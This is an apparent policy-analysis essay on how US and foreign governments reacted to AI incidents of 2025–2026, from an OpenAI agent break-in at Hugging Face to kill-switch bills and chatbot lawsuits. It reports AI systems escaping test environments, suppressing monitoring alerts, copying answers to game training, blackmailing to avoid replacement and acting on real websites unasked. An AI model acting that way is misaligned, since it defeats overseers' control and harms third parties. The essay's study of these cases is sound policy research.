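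Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million from outside users in the previous year. Their operators would have to keep the ability to shut them down and report covered incidents within 15 days. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, which at the maximum would equal the $500 million revenue threshold in 25 days.

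The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. It covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that the company offers to others. The agents began inside a test, and the model that did most of the work was an unreleased research prototype. A lawyer could answer that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face, and that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also taken part. But a company would first decide for itself whether to file a report, and it could argue that the bill did not apply.

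A kill switch also wouldn't have helped much in June. When the alert came, the staff on call apparently could have stopped the test, but they saw no need to. The problem was that OpenAI misjudged what its agents were doing. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports a related objection from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. He thinks policymakers should require monitoring, because AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down.

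So with the bill in force, a repeat of the incident would go much the same way. Its drafters could fix this fairly easily by covering internal tests and specifying when companies must stop a test in response to an alert.

### Did officials blame misalignment?

OpenAI first presented the break-in as an "unprecedented cyber incident" and drew mostly security lessons from it, though it also said it needed to strengthen its models' alignment. State officials blamed careless testing, while Lieu and Hawley blamed models that had gone rogue. No hacker was involved, so the easiest explanation other than misalignment was ruled out from the start.

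The rest of the evidence was good but imperfect. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated independently, which is more than most companies allow. But *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports Hawley's complaint that OpenAI hadn't given the two groups enough, and that they had "limited visibility" into what led up to the attack and what followed. The case was weaker on instructions. An agent that breaks into a company after being told to practise hacking, with its safeguards off, doesn't disobey its orders as plainly as one that rents a server after being told to stop.

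The best evidence for misalignment came from OpenAI's technical report in late August. According to Axios's summary, agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when the proper tools weren't working, and training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program copied the answer instead and got credit for completing the task. If training teaches a model this habit, a better-sealed test environment will contain the model but won't remove the habit.

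By November, OpenAI itself was using the word "misaligned". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson on the company's efforts to address "misaligned model activity", who also said the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. This admission was convenient for OpenAI, which looks less responsible if misalignment is a research problem that the whole industry shares.

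California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used the same facts against the company. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable". His complaint says OpenAI knowingly developed and tested models that disobey instructions, cheat and deceive their monitors. He also pointed to a report from early October in which OpenAI said agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This resembles the invented case of the agent that switched off a safety check to save time.

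This is an accusation of negligence about misalignment. Most of the bills and lawsuits that followed the break-in targeted AI developers, and few targeted hackers or Hugging Face's security. So the answer to the third question is also yes, though American politicians nearly always said "rogue AI" rather than "misalignment".

### The insider warnings of September

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in support and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, called for a slowdown.

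Much of the political activity that people credit to the Hugging Face break-in came after these warnings. One way to separate their effects is to look at the 49 days between OpenAI's announcement and Coxon's resignation. In that time the break-in led to a House bill, the two letters of 3 August and at least one state subpoena. This is a lot for an incident that hurt nobody, but almost all of it came from people whose jobs already covered cybersecurity or consumer protection.

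After 8 September, the president, the Speaker of the House and the Senate majority leader were all answering questions about AI. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The bill responds more to people who fear extinction than to the theft of test answers. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) credits the insiders with several new bipartisan efforts within a week, and with reviving older ones, including Lieu's.

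The comparison is imperfect because Congress was away for most of August and would have been busier in September anyway. The lawmakers' own words are better evidence, though they are mixed. Hawley wrote to Altman that he would investigate the hack "along with growing allegations of the existential risk" of AI. Van Hollen cited the break-in. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had "removed lingering doubts" about what agents could do. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) traces the concern in Congress that week to warnings from the industry.

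Polls can't settle it. A Quinnipiac poll in September found 73% of Americans somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). That seems closer to Coxon's fear than to worry about a break-in at a software company, but it is only a hint. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, published in October, found that 64% of adults hold that view. Just before the November elections, the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, found that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety, but that is an easy position to agree with.

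Most likely, the break-in drew the attention of a few committees and attorneys general to rogue agents, and the insiders then brought the subject to party leaders. The break-in probably also made the insiders more credible, because a researcher's warning that AI may escape control is easier to believe seven weeks after some AI has done so. Without Coxon, there would probably still have been a hearing, but much less talk of pausing AI development.

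### Did OpenAI's pause work as a second event?

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a research model had gained limited internet access. In principle, this incident had the features that made the second 737 MAX crash and WorldCom so effective at getting government attention. It happened at the same company two months after the Hugging Face incident, and it undercut OpenAI's promise of stronger controls.

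On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had done unexpected things on federal government websites over the summer. Within hours it announced the pause, which had begun several days earlier. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes one case in which agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online, which nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

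Any effect on legislation is hard to find. Three days after that report, the two senators leading the main AI talks said the talks were at a standstill. Hawley held his hearing on 30 September, but he had opened his inquiry before the pause, and senators spent much of the hearing discussing Hugging Face. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

There are at least three likely reasons. First, the agents on government websites had exposed no private information, so the agencies had little to complain about. Second, the company had stopped voluntarily, which let people see the pause as proof that voluntary caution works, much as the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management seemed to show that banks could look after themselves. Third, Congress was leaving to campaign in September 2026 and had no AI bill ready for a vote comparable to the tough bill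 that a Senate committee had approved a week before the WorldCom scandal broke.

The pause may still have kept the story in the news, and it gave California more material for its lawsuit. But it was not a second event in the stronger sense, because it did not break the deadlock.

### Why no federal law followed

Congress did not lack proposals. Several were older than the break-in, which is what Kingdon would expect:

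| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley and Blumenthal | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Introduced in 2025; sponsors still seeking a vote in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Make large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risk; limit state laws | Grew out of a June draft; under revision in November |
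| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Require a shutdown capability and let Homeland Security order its use | In a House committee at the end of November |
| Senate draft | Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz | Impose a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models; override state laws | Talks at a standstill on 29 September |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Senator John Kennedy | Require a shutdown capability that companies control | Blocked in the Senate in September |
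| Stop Rogue AI Act | Representatives Mike Lawler and Josh Gottheimer | Set national standards for tracking agents and revoking their access | Introduced |
| Ban on superintelligent AI | Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Ban it, and pause advanced AI until safety rules exist | Announced in September |

President Trump was the largest obstacle. On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Eight days later he told the United Nations that he would encourage the technology, and that American documents would now call it "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). If every member voted, overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even the ROTOR Act had fallen short of two-thirds in the House.

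Trump's main argument was about China, and many in Congress share it. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he did not want to give up America's lead. Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge, and that companies could slow down voluntarily. At the September hearing, Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both worried that China wouldn't pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, was unconvinced and asked why China's government, which tightly restricts the internet, would let rogue agents run loose in its economy.

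The argument is much stronger against a long pause than against most of the bills in the table. Reporting an incident within 15 days or keeping a working off switch would hardly give China the lead. Politicians who used the argument against "regulation" in general treated modest proposals as if they were Sanders's.

State preemption divided people who wanted a federal law. Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. AI companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, and many Republicans agree. But safety advocates fear that Congress would replace California's law with something weaker. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) shows that Obernolte and Trahan were already having this argument in June, weeks before the break-in. A safety group complained then that their draft did too little about the dangers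 of advanced AI.

One compromise is to make the federal rules a floor, so that states could keep stricter laws but not weaker ones. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would do this, though the text of the bill had not appeared by the end of the month. Lieu also says he would reject federal standards that act as a ceiling. The compromise gives companies much less of what they wanted from a federal law, so it may win Democratic support but lose Republican support.

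In the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, the best hope was the draft by Thune, the Republican majority leader, with Klobuchar and Cruz. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a stronger draft than one might expect from a Republican leader. But the negotiators disagreed about how far to go, as *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on 11 September. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

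Kennedy asked the Senate to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any one senator can stop, and the Senate blocked it. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that he had expected a broader AI bill to be impossible before the midterms and probably afterwards too.

The election campaign occupied Congress during the weeks when attention to the incident was highest. Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in late September that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. In November the Democrats won both chambers. Lieu still wants his bill passed before the current Congress ends, but some Democrats may prefer to start again in January, when they will control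 the committees.

These obstacles don't matter equally. The election will not delay the next Congress, and a floor could settle the dispute over preemption, but Trump will be president until January 2029. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says the midterms could bring a federal standard, but the standard would need his signature, a veto-proof majority, or a place in a larger bill he can't easily refuse.

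### Britain, the European Union and China

If Hugging Face had changed minds everywhere, one would expect foreign governments to cite it. The evidence that it moved them is thin.

Britain's strongest response came on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a statement from his office, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants them to agree on oversight, independent checks and incident disclosure while Britain leads the G20 in 2027. But he stressed the danger of AI that improves itself without human direction, which is a different worry from agents that cheat on a test. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he thinks international principles should come before a British AI bill. So misalignment is on the British agenda at the highest level,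 although it hasn't led to a law.

The European Union had less need of a new law because it already had the AI Act and its code of practice. The Act gave the European Commission power to fine the makers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Legislators had set that date in 2024, so it was not a response to the break-in.

China's planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), published in the Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. This fairly describes the Hugging Face agents, but also several other episodes that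 year, so it is weak evidence that the writer was thinking of the break-in.

China's statements matter more for the argument in Washington. On 14 September Trump wrote that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI. Later that month the two presidents agreed to share information about AI dangers, and by early November China was promising faster legislation. That legislation may not follow, and Chinese rules may serve political control as much as safety. Still, it is now harder for American politicians to argue that China will never restrain its AI companies.

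### Attention, agenda and policy change

**Attention.** The break-in got a lot of attention for an unusually long time. Almost four months later, it was still the main subject of a major lawsuit. Novelty must have helped, since it sounded like science fiction. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* adds that the AI companies themselves told the public it was important, whereas earlier warnings had appeared in long technical documents or come from little-known security firms. But new disclosures, Coxon and the pause also helped keep the story in the news, and nobody can say how long it would have lasted without them. By mid-November, it was competing for attention with outages at airlines, banks and email services, which the administration said were not cyberattacks.

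**Agenda.** Misalignment reached the government agenda in the United States under the name "rogue AI". It was the subject of a Senate hearing, and there were also an inquiry, several bills and investigations by state attorneys general. But it ranked lower on the agenda than the headlines suggested. On 15 September, a week after Coxon resigned, Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch, according to several who were there. Thune doubted that his own bill would get any traction "with everything going on right now".

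**Policy change.** By early December there was no new federal law or binding federal rule on misalignment. The nearest thing to policy change was in California, where Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations. That order binds the agencies, and will bind developers only if the agencies finish the regulations. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI could impose requirements sooner, but only on OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, which would have little effect on OpenAI, and a court order making the company change its practices.

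It is too early to say that the incident has failed to produce a binding federal law on misalignment. Dodd-Frank took 22 months with a friendly president, so a forecaster should wait until at least July 2028. The 5% starting estimate now looks too low for this incident, because the cause is fairly clear, the bills exist and one of their sponsors is joining the House leadership. The president's opposition makes a law less likely. A chance of about 20% by that date seems reasonable, and much of it depends on either another incident or a change of position in the White House.

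## The same test applied to other AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

The Hugging Face break-in is a single, unusual incident. Seven other cases from 2025 and 2026 show how officials reacted when the harm, the source of the report or the first explanation was different. Two involved misalignment from the start: a published test in which a model resorted to blackmail, and a report on models that misused real websites. Four were mainly about misuse. The seventh, the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, is harder to classify.

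The table counts 90 days from when the public learned of each case. A binding response here means a policy change, so hearings, investigations and demands for information don't count.

| Case | Harm | Who announced it | Cause first reported | Official response within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail test, May 2025 | None; the people in it were fictional | Anthropic | The model's own behaviour | Nothing binding |
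| Teenagers' suicides, lawsuit of August 2025 | Several deaths | Bereaved parents | A defective product | Federal inquiry and Senate hearing; California law on companion chatbots after 48 days |
| Chinese hacking campaign, November 2025 | About 30 organisations targeted, a few of them breached | Anthropic | Misuse by state-linked hackers | A congressional hearing |
| Sexualised images made with Grok, January 2026 | About 3 million images by one estimate, some of children | Victims, other users and reporters | Misuse and weak safeguards | Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok; Britain brought a new offence into force |
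| Breach of Mexican agencies, February 2026 | Nine agencies; hundreds of millions of records stolen | Security firms | Misuse by a hacker | Nothing binding |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026, and the June order | None known | Anthropic, then rival companies that warned officials | Hacking ability, then a weakness in safeguards | Executive order with a voluntary framework; export controls on two later models |
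| Unintended actions on websites, October 2026 | A false murder tip and 20 visa applications, all without effect | Anthropic | Models working around restrictions | White House demand that companies report incidents, with no stated penalty; the 90 days end on 7 January 2027 |

In the Chinese and Mexican campaigns, and in the episode behind the June order, people found ways to make AI models do work that the models' safeguards should have blocked.

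### What prompted the June order

The order of 12 June 2026 is the strongest federal action in the table, so it matters whether misalignment was among the reasons for it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

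The government gave no public explanation at first, and on 18 June a bipartisan group of House members wrote to demand one (Duncan, 2026). Reuters had seen a copy of Lutnick's letter three days earlier. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The law firm Mayer Brown's alert *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the letter's legal grounds as a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule on goods that might reach foreign military intelligence.

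The immediate trigger seems to have been a warning from other companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an administration official who said the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos' safeguards. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on the evening of 11 June and the next morning. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, wouldn't confirm or deny Amazon's part. He told a House hearing that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

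Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the models probably explains why officials used a legal order. They spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade the company, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, says the government acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive refused to fix the weakness or withdraw Fable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the weakness as narrow and says that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. Some observers suspected that the government held a grudge, because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, but Sacks denied any connection.

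These accounts disagree about how serious the weakness was and who caused the confrontation, but in all of them officials feared what a hacker or foreign spy might do with the models. Nobody said that Fable or Mythos had acted against Anthropic's intentions. The order is therefore evidence of how governments react to misuse and national security threats, not to misalignment.

Officials already had an example of misalignment two months earlier. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it disclosed that the model had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages without being told to. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that this disclosure was deep in a 244-page document. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) describes days of round-the-clock alarm among senior officials over the model's preview and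 staged release. But the binding order in June dealt with foreign access. OpenAI's agents made a similar escape in July and broke into another company, which told the public.

The June order shows how fast the government can move when it has a power that roughly fits the problem. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, about a day after the reported calls. He relaxed the order for some American organisations on 26 June, and the department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* says Anthropic had added more safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear which changes had satisfied officials.

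The order's legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown notes that three of the department's own advisory opinions had treated remote access to software as something other than an export, and that an Anthropic customer sued to overturn the order. Export controls would be even less suited to a misaligned agent, because they are meant to stop foreign buyers from getting American products, and an agent that disables its developer's safety checks may never leave the developer's own computers.

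### A blackmail test and 20 visa applications

In May 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 by giving it a role in a fictional company. The model read emails showing that the company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. NDTV reported that the model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails described the replacement as more capable and as sharing its values. The result appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), released with the model. According to The Jerusalem Post, models from other companies behaved in much the same way in later tests, at rates of up to 96%.

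Anthropic's blackmail test produced some of the clearest evidence of misalignment that any company has published. There was no hacker to blame, and the company had kept full records. But the result was easy to dismiss, because Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmail or accepting its replacement. The engineer it blackmailed was also fictional, so there was no victim who could testify.

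On 22 May 2025, the day Anthropic released the model, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment removing that provision. Its sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, argued that the ban could let technology companies keep exploiting children and others. So Congress made an important decision about AI regulation within 90 days of the blackmail test, but child safety influenced that decision far more than the test did.

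Anthropic later traced the behaviour to internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on survival, and said newer models no longer do it, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. An official who was worried in 2025 could easily read that as a bug the company had found and fixed.

The reaction to Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026 was very different, although the harm was trivial. The report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites and worked around restrictions to reach data. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives the best-known example. On 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. It submitted a form on a Philadelphia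 police site saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them 81 days later.

Another model had sent the State Department 20 visa applications, 19 of them in August. The department processed none. Even so, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, responded on the day Anthropic published its report. They said companies must report such incidents immediately and repair the damage, and that this was "not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). They didn't say what would happen to a company that refused.

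This was probably not yet a policy change. The statement named no law or penalty, and it relied partly on a September accord between President Trump and AI companies, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and discussed no new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But it commissioned a report that will cover "model control and accountability", and one of its leaders is to build a system for companies to report incidents. The task force has until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology.

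One could reasonably object that the demand was binding in practice, because after June AI companies knew that the administration might cut off their best models at a few hours' notice. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over AI firms.

The government responded to misalignment much faster in October 2026 than in May 2025, for at least three reasons. Washington was already arguing about rogue AI after the Hugging Face break-in, the task force was new and needed work, and the government's own websites were among the targets. The task force's statement called the events "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and called reporting them a "critical national security obligation". It reads like a complaint about fraud by a contractor, and it would need few changes if a human employee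 had filed the applications.

The severity of the misbehaviour explains much less. Anthropic considered these actions significantly less serious than the cases it disclosed on 30 July, in which its models broke into outside organisations, but those cases brought no comparable demand from the White House.

### Two hacking campaigns

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-linked group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, with the model doing 80 to 90% of the work. The story was front-page news, and within five weeks a House hearing considered it alongside quantum computing and the cloud. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* reports that it was all but forgotten by the new year, even though it seemed to have what an incident needs to hold attention in Washington: a famous company, a hostile government and a frightening number.

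The breach in Mexico did far more damage and got less attention. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a hacker used Claude and ChatGPT to attack nine government agencies, including the tax and electoral authorities. The hacker took records about taxpayers, government employees and victims of domestic violence, and gained administrative control of the systems that run the state of Jalisco's IT. AI did around three-quarters of the work. Officials in Jalisco and at the electoral institute denied that anyone had broken in, so even the supposed victims didn't agree that there had been an incident.

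*What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the messenger may explain the difference in attention, since Anthropic gave only the Chinese campaign a dedicated announcement. But neither case led to binding action within 90 days.

One part of the Mexican story is close to misalignment. In May 2026 the security firm Dragos reported on an attack on a water utility in Monterrey. The attackers had shown no earlier interest in the equipment that controls the water, but Claude identified those systems by itself, judged them valuable and planned a way in. According to Liu, a Dragos executive told senators at the September hearing on rogue agents that the attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Claude's developer certainly didn't intend Claude to act this way, but Claude was serving the attackers' purpose, with some initiative, so officials who heard the story would most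 naturally blame the attackers.

It may be unfair to count these two cases as failures of government. Breaking into a tax authority was already a crime, and no new American law would have enabled the police to arrest Chinese state hackers. Anthropic had also closed the Chinese group's accounts before it told the public. Officials had much less to order than in June, when they could take two models off the market with one letter.

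### Did child safety and national security bring faster action?

Both cases about children or sexual abuse led to binding action within 90 days, as did one of the three about national security. Neither misalignment case has so far, although the 90 days after the October report don't end until 7 January 2027.

The images made with Grok brought the widest response. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress people in photographs. It often did so in public replies that the victims could see. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed a day later. British regulators opened an investigation on 12 January, and in February the government brought into force an offence of creating such images without consent. The US Senate passed a bill on 13 January to let victims sue, but it also needed the House's approval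 to become law.

People could understand what had gone wrong without any theory of AI. The harm was visible, the victims were real people who could describe it, and most countries already banned sexual images of children. Hardly anyone would defend the product as it stood. An incident in which a misaligned agent edits a log file has none of these features, so it puts less pressure on the developer.

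National security was a less reliable predictor of the government's response and can't explain it by itself. The Chinese campaign involved an actual attack by a foreign government and led to a hearing. The June order took effect within hours, though nobody had yet shown that the danger it addressed had caused harm.

A better explanation is that officials acted quickly where they already had a suitable power or a nearly finished bill. The Commerce Department had export controls, and Indonesia and Malaysia could already block websites. Parliament had passed the British offence in 2025, so ministers only had to bring it into force. California's chatbot bill had been before the legislature since January 2025, seven months before the lawsuit that made it urgent. Child safety and national security have long had their own agencies, and statutes that lawyers can stretch to cover something new. Officials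 had nothing comparable to use when a model blackmailed a fictional engineer in a test.

If this explanation is right, the government response to misalignment need not stay slow. A working incident-reporting system at the White House, or California's planned safety regulations, would give officials a power they could use when the next incident happens. Until then, officials will probably respond faster to a misalignment incident if it also counts as a danger to children or the state, and they will probably deal with that danger first.

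### When an alignment failure becomes a defective product

Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. This comes partly from training, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, and people often prefer to hear that they are right. Sycophancy is usually only annoying, but a chatbot that also agrees with a delusion, or with a teenager's belief that life isn't worth living, is doing something its developer didn't intend, which is misalignment by the ordinary definition.

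In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term reactions. That same month, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, took his own life after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, saying the chatbot had validated his most harmful thoughts and that this was the predictable result of how the company had designed it. OpenAI acknowledged the same day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, but it denied responsibility and later told the court that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

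The Raines' lawyers didn't have to prove anything about the model's goals or knowledge. In a typical design-defect claim, the injured side argues that a product was dangerous and that its maker could reasonably have built a safer one. A federal judge in Florida had helped make this argument available in May 2025, when she allowed the mother of Sewell Setzer, who died at 14, to bring such claims against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

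This way of describing the problem is easier for judges and politicians to use than the word "misalignment". Judges have heard cases about dangerous cars, drugs and toys for decades. A senator who would be embarrassed to discuss whether a chatbot has aims can comfortably ask why a company sold a product that encouraged a child to despair. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to supply information about their companion chatbots, and bereaved parents testified to a Senate subcommittee.

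Most of the remedies did not require changes to the models themselves. California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and to refer users to crisis services. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. An earlier version would also have restricted features that encourage excessive use. That provision came closest to regulating what companies optimise their products for, but legislators removed it.

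If OpenAI's account is right, ChatGPT was already referring Adam Raine to help, so more referrals might have changed little had the law been in force at the time. The duty to prevent harmful content could have mattered more, but only if the company's procedure still worked after a hundred hours of conversation. The law doesn't specify how to train a model that will disagree with its user when it should.

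Character.AI voluntarily went further and stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. That is a sensible way to protect children, but it changes who uses the model without changing how the model behaves towards adults. Several of the seven further lawsuits filed against OpenAI that month were on behalf of adults.

State attorneys general came closest to addressing the underlying fault. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and asked for tests to catch such outputs before release. The request was backed by legal threats, but it was not a policy change. It does show that officials can discuss an alignment failure in fairly technical language once they have seen who it hurts.

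There is a little evidence that treating these failures as product defects helps to put misalignment on the agenda rather than using up the attention it might otherwise get. Josh Hawley chaired the hearing with the parents on 16 September 2025. By the end of the month he had introduced a bill with Senator Dick Durbin to class AI systems as products, and the bill with Richard Blumenthal that would have the government test for loss of control. He was still pressing for the second bill a year later, when he held his hearing on rogue agents. But this is only one senator, and he may have been drafting both bills well before the parents spoke.

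Like other forms of liability, the approach needs an injured person, so it couldn't apply to the blackmail test. It also works best when the harm is common enough for juries to see it and insurers to price it, but the misalignment that worries experts most may be rare until it is very serious.

### How much seven cases can prove

Three of the seven cases led to binding action within 90 days and four did not. Even if the subject made no difference at all, there would be a fair chance of finding both misalignment cases among those four:

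$$\frac{4}{7} \times \frac{3}{6} = \frac{2}{7} \approx 0.29$$

So a pattern this strong would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. The pattern also depends on small decisions, such as which date to count from. For the suicides, the count starts with the Raines' lawsuit, but the public had learned of Sewell Setzer's death from his mother's lawsuit in October 2024. If the count starts then, California's law took almost a year, only two cases led to binding action in time, and the probability of the same pattern occurring by chance rises to 5/7 × 4/6, or 48%.

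The events also overlap. The October demand followed the Hugging Face break-in, the warnings from company insiders and the September accord, so we can't know what effect 20 stray visa applications would have had in a quieter year. Alarm over Mythos Preview probably made officials quicker to act on the warnings about Fable in June. Claude models appear in five of the seven cases, which may reflect how much Anthropic publishes as well as how its models behave. The binding actions came from very different governments, and Indonesia can block a chatbot more easily than the United States can.

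The most serious weakness is that anyone who classifies these cases now knows how they ended. That knowledge could lead them to classify the suicides as a child-safety issue because a child-safety law followed, and to call the October demand non-binding because that fits the pattern. Someone who had read only the first week's news might have classified the suicides as misalignment, and one of the fastest laws in the table would then count as a response to misalignment.

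## Judging incidents that have not happened yet

A forecaster can turn the four questions into an estimate by giving each one a probability. The chance that misalignment reaches the government agenda is the product of the first three:

$$P(\text{agenda}) = P(\text{learn}) \times P(\text{hold} \mid \text{learn}) \times P(\text{blame} \mid \text{learn and hold})$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so the chance of blame is the chance that officials would blame misalignment for the incident, given that they have heard about it and are still discussing it a month or so later.

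Multiplying by the chance of adoption gives the chance of law:

$$P(\text{law}) = P(\text{agenda}) \times P(\text{adoption} \mid \text{agenda})$$

"Law" here means a binding federal statute, rule or order on misalignment within about two years.

### A worked example

The case of the hospital agent that carried on after midnight and rented a server can illustrate the arithmetic, using invented probabilities. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that officials learn of the incident, because the hospital complains, and a 0.8 chance that it then holds their attention. The chance that misalignment gets the blame is only 0.5, because the developer may persuade people that it was a billing fault. The chance that misalignment reaches the agenda is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. If the chance of adoption after that is 0.15, the chance of a law is 0.36 × 0.15 = 0.054.

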